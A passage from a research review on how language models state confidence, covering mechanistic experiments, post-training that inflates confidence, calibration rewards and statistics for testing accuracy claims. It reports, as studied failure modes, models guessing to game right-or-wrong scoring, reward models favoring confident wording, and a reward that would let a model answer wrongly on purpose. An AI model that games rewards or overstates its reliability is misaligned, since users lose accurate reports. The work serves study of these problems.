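| Plausible wrong answer | −7.7 | 10 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | −8.7 | 7 |

All four replacements lowered confidence by about the same amount, so in these cases the components respond to whether the answer is the one the model gave, not to whether it is true.

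This finding does not cover everything a model says about its confidence, because Zhao and colleagues chose cases in which inserting the truth lowered confidence. In cases where it raised confidence, the same method found ten completely different components. Small models may therefore have one mechanism that favors whatever they have said and another that sometimes detects a right answer.

### Confidence in the model's own answers

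If models favor their own answers, their confidence should fall when the same answer seems to come from someone else. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested this with six open models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They placed each of the four options either in the assistant's part of the conversation, as if the model had chosen it, or in the user's part, and then asked the model how likely the option was to be correct.

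Stated percentages averaged 18 points higher when the option appeared as the model's own answer. The difference was 35 points for Qwen3 30B, 11 for GPT-5.2 and only 1.5 for Llama 3.1 70B. The wording also changed slightly, from "the answer" to "your answer", so the position in the conversation may not explain the whole effect. If the models had been deferring to the user, they would have rated the user's answers higher.

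This result counts against the idea that the number reports a credence. A person's degree of belief that Canberra is the capital of Australia should not depend much on who said it, at least if the speaker has no special knowledge. The numbers also fail the additivity test, which requires confidence in the four options to total 100%. Depending on how the researchers asked, average confidence totaled between 198% and 315% when the options were presented as the model's answers, and between 135% and 243% when they were presented as the user's.

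Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose moving the model's answer into the user's message before asking for a confidence. On MMLU, this reduced ECE by an average of 0.18 for stated percentages. But the test favors anything that lowers confidence, because three of every four options tested are wrong, while the answers a model chooses are right much more often. If a model's chosen answers are right 80% of the time and the change lowers its confidence in them from 90% to 72%, it goes from 10 points overconfident to 8 points underconfident.

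The remedy also helped on questions without listed options, which is better evidence that it would help in normal use. It reduced ECE by 0.08 on grade-school math problems and by 0.15 on open-ended versions of MMLU questions. It is easy to try because it doesn't require access to the model's activations, but users would need to check it on their own questions before relying on the lower numbers.

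### Whether the findings conflict

The studies put different questions to different models, which accounts for much of the apparent disagreement.

| Study | Models | When the model gave its confidence | What the researchers compared or changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumaran and colleagues | 7 to 27 billion parameters | After its answer | Activations just after the answer |
| Miao and Ungar | 7 to 8 billion, mainly base models | Before any answer | Accuracy over 50 attempts |
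| Zhao and colleagues | 3 billion, with a check at 7 billion | After its answer | Selected wrong answers and their replacements |
| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues | 4 to 70 billion, and GPT-5.2 | After an answer attributed to it or to the user | The supposed source of the answer |
| Zhang and colleagues | 30 open models of various sizes | Together with its answer | Probability of the chosen option |

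Timing is the most important difference between the experiments that found perpendicular directions and the Gemma experiments. Miao and Ungar asked the model for its confidence before it answered, so it could not have used an evaluation that forms just after an answer. Predicting whether it can solve a problem is also a different task from judging a finished answer. Model size is less likely to explain the different results, because most of the Gemma results also held in a post-trained version of Qwen 2.5 7B, whose base version was one of Miao and Ungar's main models.

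Distinguishing accuracy from faithfulness resolves more of the conflict, because a stated confidence can be partly faithful and still far too high. In Gemma, the stated confidence partly reflects an internal evaluation, but that evaluation can be wrong. Other components may then raise the number further, as they seem to do in the 3-billion-parameter models.

For the models tested, this rules out the strongest form of the imitation view, that the number does not depend on any evaluation of the answer. Imitation alone would not explain why transplanting activations from an uncertain answer lowers Gemma's stated confidence in a different one. A weaker form of the view remains possible, since tone, role and wording also change the number.

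It is unresolved whether the internal evaluation tracks the truth of an answer or only the model's commitment to it. Gemma's moderate discrimination doesn't settle this, because models tend to give the same answer more consistently when they are right. A signal that tracked only commitment would therefore also partly separate right answers from wrong ones. Yax and colleagues' trained models, whose confidence followed consistency on unfamiliar topics, show how this could happen.

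A better test would use questions that a model answers the same way every time, with some answers right and others wrong. If its activations just after the answer still differed between right and wrong answers, and swapping them changed its stated confidence, the model's internal evaluation would contain information about whether an answer is true, beyond how committed the model is to it. The experiments that altered activations all used open models with at most 27 billion parameters, so the strongest current models would need the same test.

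## How training inflates stated confidence, and how it can correct it

A model's stated confidence can draw on an internal evaluation of the answer and still be far too high. Much of the excess probably comes from post-training. Predicting text gives a base model well-calibrated token probabilities, at least on multiple-choice questions. Post-training then rewards confident wording and lucky guesses, which can distort those probabilities and raise the confidence the model states. Training with other rewards can lower it again, though this works best on questions like the ones used in training.

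### Why next-word training calibrates token probabilities

During next-word training, the penalty for each token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This is a proper scoring rule, so the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show how this closes a systematic gap. Let $A$ be the set of responses to which the model gives more than some cutoff probability. The model gives the whole set a probability of $\hat p(A)$, while real text falls in it with frequency $p(A)$. Now multiply the probability of every response in $A$ by a factor $s$, and rescale so that all probabilities still add up to 1. Apart from a constant, the average penalty becomes

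$$L(s)=-p(A)\ln s+\ln\bigl(1-\hat p(A)+s\,\hat p(A)\bigr)$$

The penalty's slope at $s=1$ is $\hat p(A)-p(A)$. If the model gives the set a probability of 0.8 and the true frequency is 0.7, the slope is 0.1, so making $s$ a little smaller lowers the penalty. A model flexible enough to make this adjustment should end up with almost no gap between the two.

The argument covers a single cutoff, so it establishes less than a low ECE would. It also concerns agreement with text, not truth. These are the same when the text is an exam printed with its correct answers. Nothing similar ties the words "I am 90% sure" to the model's own accuracy, as the imitation view holds.

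A calibrated base model can still produce many falsehoods. If it has no information about a person's birthday and has to name a date, it should spread its probability over the whole year. The software then picks one date, which is almost certainly wrong. Kalai and Vempala argued in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that good text predictors should make such errors even under ideal conditions. For arbitrary facts like birthdays, the expected error rate is at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. In *Why language models hallucinate*, a web article about the later paper, OpenAI adds that such errors are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer.

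### How preference training inflates stated confidence

Researchers noticed early that post-training could harm calibration. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues had models label answers "true" or "false" and used the probability of the label as a measure of the model's confidence. They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would be right. A figure in OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report shows that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but became less so after reinforcement learning.

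That figure concerns token probabilities. Also in 2023, Tian and colleagues found that models trained on human preferences stated confidences that were better calibrated than their token probabilities. But Cacioli (2026) notes in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* that the stated confidences were still too high when the prompt simply asked for them.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) identified the *reward model* as a likely cause of overconfidence. This second model replaces human judges during preference training. It is trained on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, to score the preferred one higher. Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to produce responses that score well.

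Leng and colleagues took response pairs from RewardBench, a test set for reward models, and attached random confidence scores on a scale from 0 to 10, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When two copies of the same response differed only in this score, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher confidence score, even if the response was the rejected one from its original pair. An assistant trained against such a reward model can raise its reward by stating a higher number without improving its answer.

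The researchers also tested two assistants on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Their stated confidences were spread over the scale before preference training and bunched near the top afterwards. One of the two learned directly from preference pairs, without a separate reward model, and showed the same change. The experiments don't establish where the bias comes from. Preference data rarely contain explicit confidence scores, so the reward models may have learned to associate confident wording more generally with preferred answers.

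Leng and colleagues tested two corrections, neither of which needs an answer key. One retrains the reward model to favor high confidence on preferred responses and low confidence on rejected ones. On grade-school math problems, it reduced the ECE of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by 6.4 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points. The other leaves the reward model alone and adds an adjustment to the reward:

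$$2\,(\hat r-\bar r)(c-0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the reward for the response with its confidence removed, $\bar r$ is a running average of recent rewards, and $c$ is the stated confidence as a fraction. A response one point above average gains 0.8 if the model stated 90% and loses 0.8 if it stated 10%.

Both corrections lowered calibration error, but the adjustment is not a proper scoring rule. It is linear in $c$, so a model does best by stating 100% when the expected reward is even slightly above average, and 0% when it is slightly below. The adjustment can teach a model which answers deserve more confidence, but not how much confidence to state.

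### The incentive to guess

Training for math and other checkable tasks usually replaces the reward model with an answer key. A right answer gets 1 point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" gets 0. A guess with probability $p$ of being right gets $p$ points on average, so guessing scores better than "I don't know" whenever $p > 0$.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that benchmarks create the same incentive. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. A model that declines to answer the other 40 scores 60, while one that guesses scores about 70 but gives about 30 wrong answers. A developer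 who wants to lead the ranking will prefer the model that guesses.

Their remedy is to write a confidence threshold $t$ into the instructions and subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for each error. Answering then earns, on average,

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. (The 2025 paper lists 2 points for 75%, but that is the penalty for a threshold of two thirds.) With a penalty of 3 points, the cautious model in the example still scores 60, while the guesser drops to about −20.

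A model that answers exactly when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold is *behaviorally calibrated*, in the paper's terms. The model doesn't have to state a percentage, and a tester can check its calibration by varying the threshold and counting errors.

The incentive to guess explains why models answer when they should decline, but not by itself why they then write "95%". A right-or-wrong reward ignores that number. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that such a reward does nothing to lower confidence in a wrong answer. Preference training can raise stated confidence, and later training on an answer key then gives the model no incentive to lower it.

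### Objections to the guessing account

Some evidence fits the account. Kirichenko and colleagues reported in 2025 that training models to reason made them 24% worse on average at declining questions they should not answer. That average comes from only two pairs of models, according to *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026).

Showing that incentives are the cause is harder, since a model may invent an answer simply because it can't recall the real one. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues mention both lack of knowledge and incentives but don't separate them by experiment. It proposes comparing requests about obscure but real works with requests that have no true answer. The model is about equally unable to answer both, but honest responses to them would differ.

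*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) raises a more radical objection, that incentives have nothing to act on because no state inside a language model corresponds to "I do not know." It argues that a model can't distinguish a faint statistical pattern from missing information, so declining to answer is only a learned phrase that certain cues trigger. The experiments on Gemma count against the strong form of this claim, because Gemma's stated confidence depends partly on an internal evaluation. A weaker form is more plausible, that a model may have no internal sign that a belief is false when it holds that belief as firmly as a true one.

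*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) casts doubt on this remedy, because it found that open models often failed to follow a scoring rule stated in the prompt. In one condition, raising the threshold lowered the share of questions they declined by 5.5 percentage points instead of raising it. On up to 40% of questions, one model version made combinations of decisions that a model with fixed beliefs could not make if it followed the rule, such as declining at a low threshold and answering at a higher one. Mentioning the option to decline can by itself make a model decline more often, so a rise in "I don't know" answers does not prove that the model has understood the penalty.

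This doesn't refute the diagnosis, because a model trained on right-or-wrong scores could easily fail to follow a new rule in its prompt. But it means printing thresholds in benchmark instructions won't be enough unless developers also train models to follow them.

### How a common training step hides the penalty

In an earlier attempt at such training, Wu and colleagues used the $t/(1-t)$ penalty at randomly chosen thresholds, but the model's error rate barely changed with the threshold in the prompt. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces this failure to Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method.

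GRPO samples a group of responses to each question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result determines how strongly training makes that response more or less likely.

The division can cancel the effect of a penalty's size. If half the responses in a group are right and half are wrong, right answers end up with +1 and wrong ones with −1, whether the penalty for an error is 1 point or 9. The size matters only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and refusals, and He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training.

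The same step can make forecasts overconfident, as Bereket and Leskovec showed in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025). Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and half the forecasts in each group state 70% and half state 90%. The two forecasts have the same expected squared error. The 90% forecast is better by 0.08 when the event happens and worse by 0.32 when it doesn't, but the event is four times as likely to happen as not. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two differences equal in size, so four groups favor 90% for every one that favors 70%, and training pushes the forecasts too high.

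Leaving out the division restored calibration in that study. The distortion doesn't always produce overconfidence; *AlphaBet* (2026) shows that it can also flatten a forecast or move probability from one outcome to another.

He and colleagues dropped the division. They also scaled down the rewards for questions with high thresholds, which would otherwise dominate the training because the penalty grows without limit as the threshold approaches 100%. They multiplied all the rewards at threshold $t$ by $(1-t)^b$ and gradually raised $b$ from 0 to 1. This shrinks gains and losses by the same factor, so the model should still answer exactly when its chance of being right exceeds $t$.

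The method taught a single 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to respond to the threshold. Averaged over eight benchmarks, the model declined about 19% of questions at a threshold of 10% and 49% at a threshold of 90%. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. On difficult competition math, its behavior kept changing smoothly up to a threshold of 95%, although the thresholds used in training stopped at 90%. By contrast, *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* found that a version of Olmo 3 trained on thresholds did not follow new ones consistently.

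Obscure facts remained a problem. On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of short factual questions, a 30-billion-parameter model trained with the new method got only 8.3% of questions right when it had to answer them all. When it could decline, its accuracy on the questions it answered was still about 37 percentage points too low, averaged over the thresholds. Ordinary training did equally badly on that measure. The new model made fewer errors because it declined more questions, but it could hardly distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

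### A reward for accurate confidence

Another approach asks the model for an answer and a confidence, and rewards both. Damani and colleagues call theirs RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. With $z=1$ for a right answer, $z=0$ for a wrong one and $q$ for the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R=z-(q-z)^2$$

This is the usual point for a right answer, minus the Brier score. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

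$$p-\bigl[(q-p)^2+p(1-p)\bigr]=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

For any answer, the model does best by stating $q=p$, which gives an expected reward of $p^2$. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. In theory, then, the model can learn to state its confidence honestly without losing accuracy.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier score alone, a model can earn the maximum by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. The form of the penalty also matters. If the logarithmic score replaces the squared error, an answer with calibrated confidence $p$ earns $p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)$ on average.

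| True chance of being right | Brier score alone | Correctness plus logarithmic score | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | −0.25 | −0.19 | 0.25 |
| 80% | −0.16 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With the logarithmic version, a model that reports its confidence honestly scores higher with an answer that is certain to be wrong than with one that has a 50% chance of being right. It would score higher by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. This happens because the logarithmic score's penalties have no upper limit, so one point for correctness can't always outweigh them.

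RLCR is closely related to the threshold penalty. Suppose a user accepts an answer only if $q$ is at least $t$, gaining $1-t$ if it is right and losing $t$ if it is wrong. These are the rewards in Kalai and colleagues' scheme, scaled by $1-t$. Adding up the results over every possible threshold gives

$$2\int_0^q (z-t)\,dt=2zq-q^2=z-(q-z)^2$$

The last step holds because $z^2=z$ when $z$ is 0 or 1. As He and colleagues prove, RLCR therefore rewards a stated confidence as if it had to be useful to users with every possible tolerance for error.

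### Results with RLCR

Damani and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each with several paragraphs. In two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the two paragraphs needed to answer, so that the model would often lack information. They then tested it on the same kind of question and on six unfamiliar datasets, including trivia, math and graduate-level science.

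| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Unfamiliar accuracy | Unfamiliar ECE | Unfamiliar AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The right-or-wrong reward seems to have improved calibration on HotpotQA, but only because accuracy rose. After training, the model got 37% of the questions wrong, its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37, and its AUROC was 0.50, as expected if it stated 100% confidence in every answer. The same pattern holds on the unfamiliar questions, where the base model's average confidence had been at most about 93%, so stated confidence rose to its maximum even though the reward ignored it.

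Compared with either alternative, RLCR almost eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA and roughly halved it on unfamiliar tasks, though the remaining expected calibration error of 0.21 is still large. When the model gave several different answers to the same question, its confidences in them added up to about 100% on HotpotQA but often to more on other tasks.

The RLCR prompt also asks the model to analyze its uncertainty before stating a number, so the researchers tested the analysis and the reward separately. Without the written analysis, the RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09. Adding the analysis to the model with the right-or-wrong reward lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward.

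Experiments with other rewards gave similar results. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) trained three small models with a series of rewards, ranging from correctness alone to ones that punish overconfidence more heavily. The models were generally less overconfident under rewards later in the series, except for one that often failed to give its answer in the required format.

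A simpler method works for models that choose from a fixed list and report a probability for each option. *SanSi* (2026) picks an option at random according to those probabilities. The reward is 1 if the option is right or 0 if it is wrong, minus the probability the model gave that option. On average, this moves the model toward a lower Brier score. Over three runs, ECE ranged from 0.064 to 0.093, compared with 0.079 to 0.100 for ordinary supervised training. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) does not use reinforcement learning at all. If the right option is known for every training question, a developer can minimize a proper score directly and avoid the noise of random choices.

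### How well trained confidence carries over

In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) repeated RLCR on three models, training them on math problems. Each pair of figures below lists the result for the right-or-wrong reward first and for RLCR second.

| Model | Math accuracy | Math ECE | Unfamiliar ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.9%, 54.8% | 0.40, 0.22 | 0.50, 0.20 |
| Qwen3 8B | 66.6%, 66.0% | 0.32, 0.16 | 0.48, 0.22 |
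| Llama 8B (trained on DeepSeek-R1 output) | 59.5%, 52.1% | 0.35, 0.29 | 0.53, 0.28 |

The gain on unfamiliar tasks replicated in all three models. But the Llama model lost 7 points of math accuracy, so training for honest confidence can reduce accuracy in practice. The math ECE for Qwen2.5 7B was also twice the 0.10 that Damani and colleagues reported for it. Lee and Lee included harder competition problems in their average, which may explain much of the difference.

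Their own method, RL-ARC, also asks the model how confident it is in its reasoning. It penalizes that confidence when the answer is wrong, and any mismatch between the two confidences when the answer is right. ECE on unfamiliar tasks fell further, to between 0.16 and 0.19. Part of this gain may come from a bias toward caution, because the extra penalties make the reward improper. If both penalties have a weight of 1, a model with a 50% chance of being right does best by stating 40%. That helps a model that is overconfident on unfamiliar questions, but it would harm one that was already well calibrated.

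#### What the model learns

In the study by Yax and colleagues, trained confidence followed accuracy near the training data and followed consistency elsewhere, which suggests why confidence training might transfer only in part. Before training, stated confidence correlated with accuracy at 0.04. After training, on topics missing from the training questions, the confidence that a probe read from the activations correlated with accuracy at 0.73.

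The confidence of a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model had a correlation of 0.99 with its accuracy on the arithmetic test, which closely resembled its training problems. On medical specialties it had not trained on, its confidence correlated more strongly with the consistency of its answers (0.94) than with their accuracy (0.81). The model never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, even on the many questions where its accuracy was close to zero.

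Yax and colleagues interpret this as two kinds of self-knowledge. A model can learn its track record on familiar topics, much as an outside observer could, and it can detect its own consistency, meaning how strongly it leans toward one answer. Knowledge of consistency appeared early in training and carried over to new fields, while knowledge of the track record came later and did not carry over. Neither would reveal an error that the model makes consistently in a new field. That would fit RLCR's weaker results on unfamiliar tasks and the failure of threshold training on obscure facts, but neither of those experiments measured consistency. The models Yax and colleagues studied were also small and answered without written reasoning, which might have exposed some of the errors.

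#### The need for examples of low confidence

A model also needs practice at stating low confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* found that, before any confidence training, three open models stated confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. Reinforcement learning can reward only the values a model produces, and the strength of each update is proportional to how often the model produces that value. If it writes "30%" once in a thousand responses, even a large reward has little effect.

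When the researchers applied RLCR to Qwen3 8B, ECE fell but AUROC did not improve, because the model's stated confidence had only shifted among a few high values. Its accuracy dropped by 39.1% from an easier set of math problems to a harder one, while its average confidence dropped by only 9.7%.

To solve this, they first fine-tune the model on a balanced range of confidences. The model attempts each question 50 times, and each response gets a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and that response's result (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If 60% of attempts succeed, the right answers get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%, so the average is still 60%. The training set then includes equal numbers of examples for each target. The model learns low confidence from its wrong answers without learning to imitate their reasoning. Starting reinforcement learning from this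 fine-tuned model improved both calibration and discrimination for all five methods they tested.

Cacioli's experiment on Gemma 3 4B shows what can happen when low-confidence examples are missing. Following a preregistered plan, Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and fine-tuned the model to state a confidence based on how many were right. To avoid teaching the model falsehoods, Cacioli kept only the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was correct, and nearly all of these had high confidence targets. After training, AUROC had fallen from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%, so the experiment failed under its preregistered rules.

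Cacioli then restored the other 893 questions, which was not part of the plan. AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control with shuffled confidence targets stayed at 0.501. Discrimination improved more than calibration did. The model now wrote either 5% or 95% almost every time, and it was right on 22.3% of the answers it labeled 5% and 77.1% of those it labeled 95%, so each label was about 17 or 18 points too extreme. Accuracy still fell by 7.5 points, and on MMLU, which was not part of the training, AUROC reached only 0.616. One small model and an unplanned repair can't settle how well the method works, but the earlier failure has a clear explanation, which is that a model can't learn when to be unsure if nearly all its training examples have high confidence targets.

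### What laboratories disclose

The large laboratories have published more about methods and incentives than about their products. OpenAI's researchers have explained why grading only on accuracy rewards guessing, and the company argues that models should decline to answer when uncertain. The researchers' 2025 paper proposes changes to benchmarks but doesn't report training a commercial model with error penalties. Researchers at ByteDance Seed, a laboratory of TikTok's parent company, worked on He and colleagues' threshold training and released the code, but the experiments used open Qwen models.

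Neither publication establishes whether the chatbots that most people use have been trained for calibration. The technical reports that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense examined gave no calibration results, and a laboratory could train for calibration without disclosing it. The best evidence about a particular model is therefore a test of its stated confidences.

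## How to test a stated number against measured error

Suppose a company uses a language model to copy totals, dates and supplier names from invoices into its accounts, and the model states that its work is 99% accurate. Testing that number takes seven steps, and several of the worst testing mistakes happen before anyone counts the model's errors.

1. Restate the claim so that it can fail. "99% accurate" could refer to whole invoices or to single entries. If each invoice has ten entries and errors fall at random, a model that gets 99% of entries right gets only about 90% of invoices completely right. Here the claim will be that at least 99% of invoices come out with no error. A number that no outcome could contradict, such as a model's probability of being conscious, drops out at this step.
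2. Fix the set of cases. The tester might take every invoice the company received in October and draw 100 at random. Choosing only clean, typed ones would test a different claim.
3. Decide what counts as an error. Is "Acme Ltd" acceptable for "Acme Limited"? Is a blank entry wrong?
4. Record the number before anyone knows the answers, along with the model version and the exact prompt.
5. Collect enough cases to distinguish the claim from the alternatives that matter.
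6. Compare the recorded number with the errors.
7. Report the uncertainty in the result, not only the result.

### The invoice test

A clerk checks the 100 invoices and finds errors in 6 of them. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of 6 or more errors would be

$$1-\sum_{k=0}^{5}\binom{100}{k}\,0.01^k\,0.99^{100-k}\approx 0.0005$$

or about 1 in 2,000. That is strong evidence against the claim.

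The best estimate of the error rate is 6%, with a 95% interval from 2.2% to 12.6%. If the true error rate were 2.2%, a test of this size would produce 6 or more errors only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 12.6%, 6 or fewer errors would be equally rare. A more accurate statement than "99%" would be "about 94%, and probably between 87% and 98%".

The tester might want to run each invoice ten times to get 1,000 results. Whether that helps depends on whether the claim is about these invoices or new ones of the same kind, a distinction Ye (2026) draws in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*. Repeated runs give a precise answer about these 100 invoices, but they add no new invoices. Ye cites a study of repeated runs on coding problems in which the usual interval, calculated as if every run were a separate case, was about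 twice as wide as it should have been for the same problems and about half as wide as it should have been for new ones.

### How many cases a claim needs

One hundred invoices were enough to reject the claim, but they could never have confirmed it. Suppose the clerk had found no errors in $n$ invoices. The highest error rate $p$ that is still plausible at the 95% level satisfies

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

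because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A hundred clean invoices leave room for an error rate of 3%. It takes about 300 to support "99%" and about 3,000 to support "99.9%". A single error in those 3,000 raises the bound to about 0.16%, and the tester then needs roughly 4,700 invoices in all, with no second error.

Better models are therefore harder to check. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) turns this into a general result about calibration. When a test is so small that it would contain fewer than about one error on average, no method can reliably detect a calibration gap as large as the error rate.

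Small differences between stated values are expensive to verify too. Suppose a model labels some answers 87% and others 88%, and both labels are exactly right. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, a tester needs

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.87\times 0.13+0.88\times 0.12)}{(0.88-0.87)^2}\approx 17{,}000$$

answers at each value. The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm risk and the 0.84 from the chance of detection. Telling 80% from 90% takes only about 200 answers at each value, so a test of ordinary size can check ten-point steps but not one-point steps.

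Testers comparing two models can use fewer questions if they give both models the same ones and average the question-by-question differences in score. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, did this with about 1,500 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. They found that Claude Opus 4.6 had a Brier score 0.009 worse than the older Opus 4.1, although the two models' separate intervals overlapped. Calibration error is noisier than the Brier score. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) drew repeated samples of labeled questions to find how many were needed to confirm that a base model had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than its post-trained version. One comparison needed about 750.

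### Noise in expected calibration error

Even a perfectly calibrated model usually has an ECE above zero. Suppose a group contains 20 answers, each with a stated confidence of 80% and a true 80% chance of being right. On average 16 will be right, but 14 or 18 would be unremarkable, and ECE counts a deviation in either direction as error. For $n$ answers with true accuracy $a$, the average deviation is about

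$$\sqrt{\frac{2a(1-a)}{\pi n}}$$

which is 0.07 here. If every group in the test resembles this one, the reported ECE will be near 0.07 for a model with no calibration error at all. With 80 answers per group it falls to about 0.036, and with 2,000 to 0.007.

A tester can simulate how much ECE noise alone would produce on a particular test. The tester keeps the model's stated confidences, marks each answer right or wrong at random with the stated probability, calculates ECE, and repeats this a thousand times. If the real ECE lies within the simulated range, the test has not detected any miscalibration. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) made this kind of comparison for models that estimated success rates on cybersecurity benchmarks. Where each observed rate came from 40 tasks, every model's ECE fell within the range expected from noise, which reached about 4 or 5 percentage points. On a benchmark with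 1,507 tasks, noise could explain only 0.6 points, and every model exceeded that, with an ECE between 2.1 and 4.5 points. The smaller benchmarks could not reveal errors of that size.

Wang argues that a famous 2017 result fails this check because the ECE it reported for an image classifier after correction, 0.012, is smaller than its test could resolve. For the 14,042 questions of MMLU, a knowledge test, Wang puts the smallest resolvable difference in calibration at about 0.028, compared with 0.006 for accuracy. These limits come from a formula for how fast the error shrinks as tests grow, with its unknown constant set to 1, so they are rough guides.

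Larger groups reduce noise but can hide real errors, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out. If half the answers in a group have a stated confidence of 91% and are right 96% of the time, and the other half have a stated confidence of 99% and are right 94% of the time, the group's average confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so the gap is zero although both stated numbers are wrong. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that binned ECE can be too high or too low for this reason, and that the best number of groups grows with the size of the test.

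*V-ECE* (2026) avoids the upward bias by fitting a correction on one part of the answers and measuring how much it improves the score on the rest. A correction that only fits noise will not improve the score on new answers, so a well-calibrated model does not look miscalibrated.

### Faults in the test itself

Testing more cases does not correct for mistakes in the answer key. If 2% of the key's entries are wrong, a model that gets 99% of invoices right will appear to get about 97% right. The clerk should therefore recheck the 6 apparent errors and a random sample of the 94 invoices that passed. Rechecking only the failures favors the model, because it misses invoices on which the model and the key share the same mistake. If 2 of the 6 apparent errors turn out to be typing mistakes in the key, 4 real errors remain. A model with a 1% error rate would make at least that many about 2% of the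 time, so the claim still looks doubtful.

Leaked questions are another problem, since a model that saw them in training may recall the answers. Michael and colleagues think leakage is likely for public datasets such as SciQ, a set of science trivia questions on which nearly all their models looked underconfident. Leakage may have contributed to that result, because recall can raise a model's accuracy without raising its stated confidence as much.

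Related cases carry less information than their number suggests. Suppose the 100 invoices come from 20 suppliers, with $m=5$ from each, and a layout that confuses the model once tends to confuse it again. If $\rho$ is the correlation between errors on invoices from the same supplier, the test is worth only

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent invoices, or 33 when $\rho$ is 0.5. The forecasting platform Metaculus handles this by giving related questions less weight in its tournaments for AI systems, as Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results* explains.

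Researchers also differ in how they handle refusals. Michael and colleagues dropped responses they could not read, along with 54 in which a model hedged with words like "maybe", and then kept only the questions that every model had answered. That cut their set of law school logic puzzles from 230 to 86. ffrench-Constant and colleagues instead scored refusals as random guesses, arguing that dropping them makes a model that refuses the hard questions look better than it is. Li and colleagues lost about a quarter of one model's answers because the software could not read them. Dropping refusals is reasonable for a claim about the answers a model gives, but not for a claim about all the work it receives, because someone at the company still has to enter any invoices the invoice model leaves blank.

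Finally, the test should use the same prompt that users will, since wording affects both accuracy and stated confidence. If a tester tries twenty prompts and reports the one with the lowest ECE, that low score is partly due to luck, so the chosen prompt needs a second test on new cases.

### Forecasting as a test without leaked answers

A model cannot have already seen the answer to a question about a future event. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four AI systems search the web about 24 hours before each of the tournament's 104 matches and state probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. The systems were Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok.

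All four were underconfident. The outcomes they rated most likely happened more often than their stated probabilities implied, and their ECEs ranged from 0.068 for Gemini to 0.116 for Claude. But noise alone would produce an ECE of about 0.08 if the forecasts were spread evenly across about five groups. The four results are also not independent, because the systems agreed on the most likely outcome in 92% of matches. The tournament also had fewer upsets than bookmakers expected. Teams that the betting odds gave about a 62% chance won 78% of the time, so the bookmakers looked underconfident as well.

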